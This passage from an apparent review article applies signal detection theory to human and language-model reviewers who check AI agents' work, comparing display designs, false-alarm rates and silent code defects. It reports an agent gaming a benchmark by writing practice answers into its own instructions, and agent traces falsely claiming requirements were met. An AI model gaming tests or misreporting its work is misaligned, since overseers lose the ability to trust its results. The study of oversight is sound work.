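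If we nevertheless treat the results as hits and false alarms, d′ rises from 1.43 to 2.07 with HANSEL. The standard error of the difference is about 0.61, so the evidence for this rise is no stronger than in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial. The evidence that people were faster with HANSEL is much stronger. Correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with it and 168 without it, and the difference was nearly the same across all trials. People also rated their effort lower with HANSEL, at 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.4 without it.

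AgentGUI, a display for following several long-running agents at once, saved more time on a different kind of task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs, such as where the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration also fell.

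People correctly answered about 37 questions per hour with AgentGUI and about 20 with the dashboard. One low score of 50% with the dashboard explains some of the gap in accuracy, but the difference in speed is still large. Finding out what an agent did is only part of deciding whether its work is sound. The participants gave no verdicts on the runs, so hits and false alarms can't be counted.

One of the runs would have made a good test case for reviewers. The agent had to improve the instructions for answering a set of medical questions, and it broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into those instructions. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues could repeat the study with more runs, some with the same fault, and ask people which they would reject.

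Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of how many faults people catch. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) had 37 people compare a conventional chat display with one that shows what an agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently contain. Both displays replayed runs with the same outcomes, so any difference in the ratings came from the display rather than the agent's success. People reported more trust and more control over recovery from mistakes with the new display. More trust is useful when the agent's work is sound, but it could make people miss more faults when it isn't.

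### Longer accounts and more false alarms

Organisations also use one language model to review the work of another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how the first model's account of its own checking affects the reviewing model. The reviewers were five language models, so the results do not show how people would respond. But the study applies signal detection theory directly to the review of AI work, and its large number of judgements makes the pattern in its results easy to see.

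The overseers judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one, the user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommended restaurant met all three requirements in the sound version and was too expensive in the faulty one. The evidence always included a review that exposed the fault. The recommendation came with no account of the work, a concise account, a detailed account, or a detailed account plus a claim to have rechecked the requirement at issue.

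There were 4,551 usable judgements. In half of the cases, each piece of evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. The table gives the results for the cases without labels, pooled over the five models.

| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
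| Detailed, with a claimed recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts led the models to reject more sound work, but not to accept faulty work, and d′ did not consistently fall. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which alone could have suggested that the models had become worse at recognising faults.

Because the hit rate was nearly perfect, this conclusion is less secure than so many judgements would normally make it. Without an account, the models missed only about four of 285 faulty recommendations, and with a detailed account they missed none. If they had still missed four with the detailed account, d′ would have been about 1.90 instead of 2.66, which would have looked like a loss of sensitivity. Because there were no misses, the 2.66 also depends partly on the length of the test. A better test would use faults that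 the models sometimes miss, such as ones that the evidence only weakly indicates.

The models behind the pooled figures also differed widely. With the longest account, the false-alarm rate of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 58% to 96%. For the two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, it rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should therefore measure that model's own false-alarm rate.

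Labelling the evidence helped every model. False alarms fell from 592 to 342, or from about 52% of sound recommendations to 30%. Without labels, about 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms were that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. Nobody who classified the reasons found this one when the evidence was labelled. But labels removed only part of the problem, because longer accounts still increased false alarms in three of the five models.

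Chen and colleagues treat the effect of labels as part of the criterion shift. Better evidence seems at least as good an explanation, because false alarms fell sharply while hits stayed near 100%. For example, a complaint about high prices is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know which restaurant it concerns. Designers of displays for human reviewers could easily test the effect of labels too.

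Chen and colleagues also calculate when the extra false alarms would be worth accepting. Compared with no account, a detailed one cuts the miss rate by 1.4 percentage points and raises the false-alarm rate by 21 points. With equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, these effects balance if a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm (21/1.4). At a prevalence of 1%, there are 99 sound cases for every faulty one, so the break-even ratio rises to about 1,500. Both ratios depend on the same four misses.

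### Silent defects in code

Programmers face a similar problem when a coding agent's work passes the available tests but still contains a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges.

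Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Success ranged from one in 12 to nine in 12, depending on the task. Those who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Programmers who find a defect also have to fix it and test the result, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped the others.

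The misses can be sorted much like misses in visual search. In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. In five, they produced it but misread it, and in four, they recognised the defect but did not fix it. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, often by rerunning the example supplied with the task. A display that pointed out untested requirements could therefore prevent more misses than one that explained test results more clearly.

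Participants did two rounds of three tasks, and between rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their tests also became more relevant to the task, which suggests that at least some of them had learned better places to look. Practice alone could have produced these changes. The feedback may also have taught people to expect faults. One participant reported suspecting a trap after failing a task that had seemed fine.

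We would need the false-alarm rate in each round to tell better detection from greater suspicion. The study included 72 usable tasks with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly rejected or altered it. If they had done so in 5% of those tasks in the first round and 15% in the second, d′ would have been about 1.06 in both rounds, and the whole improvement would look like a change of criterion. If the rate had stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen to about 1.68. Greater suspicion can also make people search longer and so find more defects, although suspicion alone cannot fix them.

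### Confidence in missed faults

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were usually confident even when they left a silent defect unresolved. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they resolved the defect. Reviewers who miss a fault may therefore not feel unsure enough to ask a colleague to look at the case.

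In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial, the new display raised people's average confidence in their misses from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, across 11 missed faults. The checklist may have contributed, because it relied on the agent's own claims and showed a green tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement.

This rise in confidence could also make faults harder to find later. With the old display, people were less confident when they passed a faulty answer (3.6) than when they passed a sound one (5.1), so an audit that concentrated on low-confidence passes would have found many of the missed faults. With the new display, confidence was about the same for faulty and sound passed answers (4.8 and 4.7), so it would not have helped an audit find the faults. There were only 11 missed faults per display, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that the reconstructed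 rise in d′ reflects better evidence.

HANSEL raised average confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven, although the increase in correct answers was not statistically significant. In Hossain and colleagues' trial, people's stated confidence was closer to the outcome with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log. A display can therefore summarise the evidence without making people overconfident.

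### Comparing what the trials measured

The table shows the main results of each study, including Suh and colleagues' trial of Atlas, with the older or simpler display first. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Study | Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Time per case | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 people | 54%, 54% (reconstructed) | 8%, 0% (reconstructed) | 233 s, 221 s | – |
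| Hossain and colleagues, log and ledger | 40 people | 68%, 76% | 13%, 14% | 39 s, 33 s (medians) | 44, 43 (raw TLX) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 people | Right answers when the agent was wrong: 61%, 68% | Wrong answers when the agent was right: 11%, 4% | 168 s, 130 s (correct answers only) | Effort 4.4, 2.9 out of 7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 people | – | – | 145 s, 90 s per question | Lower with AgentGUI |
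| Suh and colleagues | 14 people | – | – | Fixed | 60, 44 (TLX) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, one display | 36 people | 39% | – | 10.8 min if resolved, 5.8 min if missed | – |
| Chen and colleagues, no account and detailed account | 5 language models | 99%, 100% | 39%, 60% | – | – |

Only the trials by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues provide hits, false alarms and time for people who judged each case. Neither trial measured how long it takes to follow up a flag. In both, half of the cases were faulty, a far higher share than a monitor would usually see.

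Both teams collected a confidence rating with each verdict, so they could still compare the displays by their ROC curves instead of by d′. They would learn more from the finished trials with little extra work, although this could not make up for the small number of cases.

Larger trials are difficult to run because agents' work takes so long to review. With the old display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial, each case took 233 seconds. At that rate, the 400 cases per reviewer in the design described earlier would take almost 26 hours. Recruiting more reviewers and giving each fewer cases would be more practical, provided that the trial still covered many different faults.
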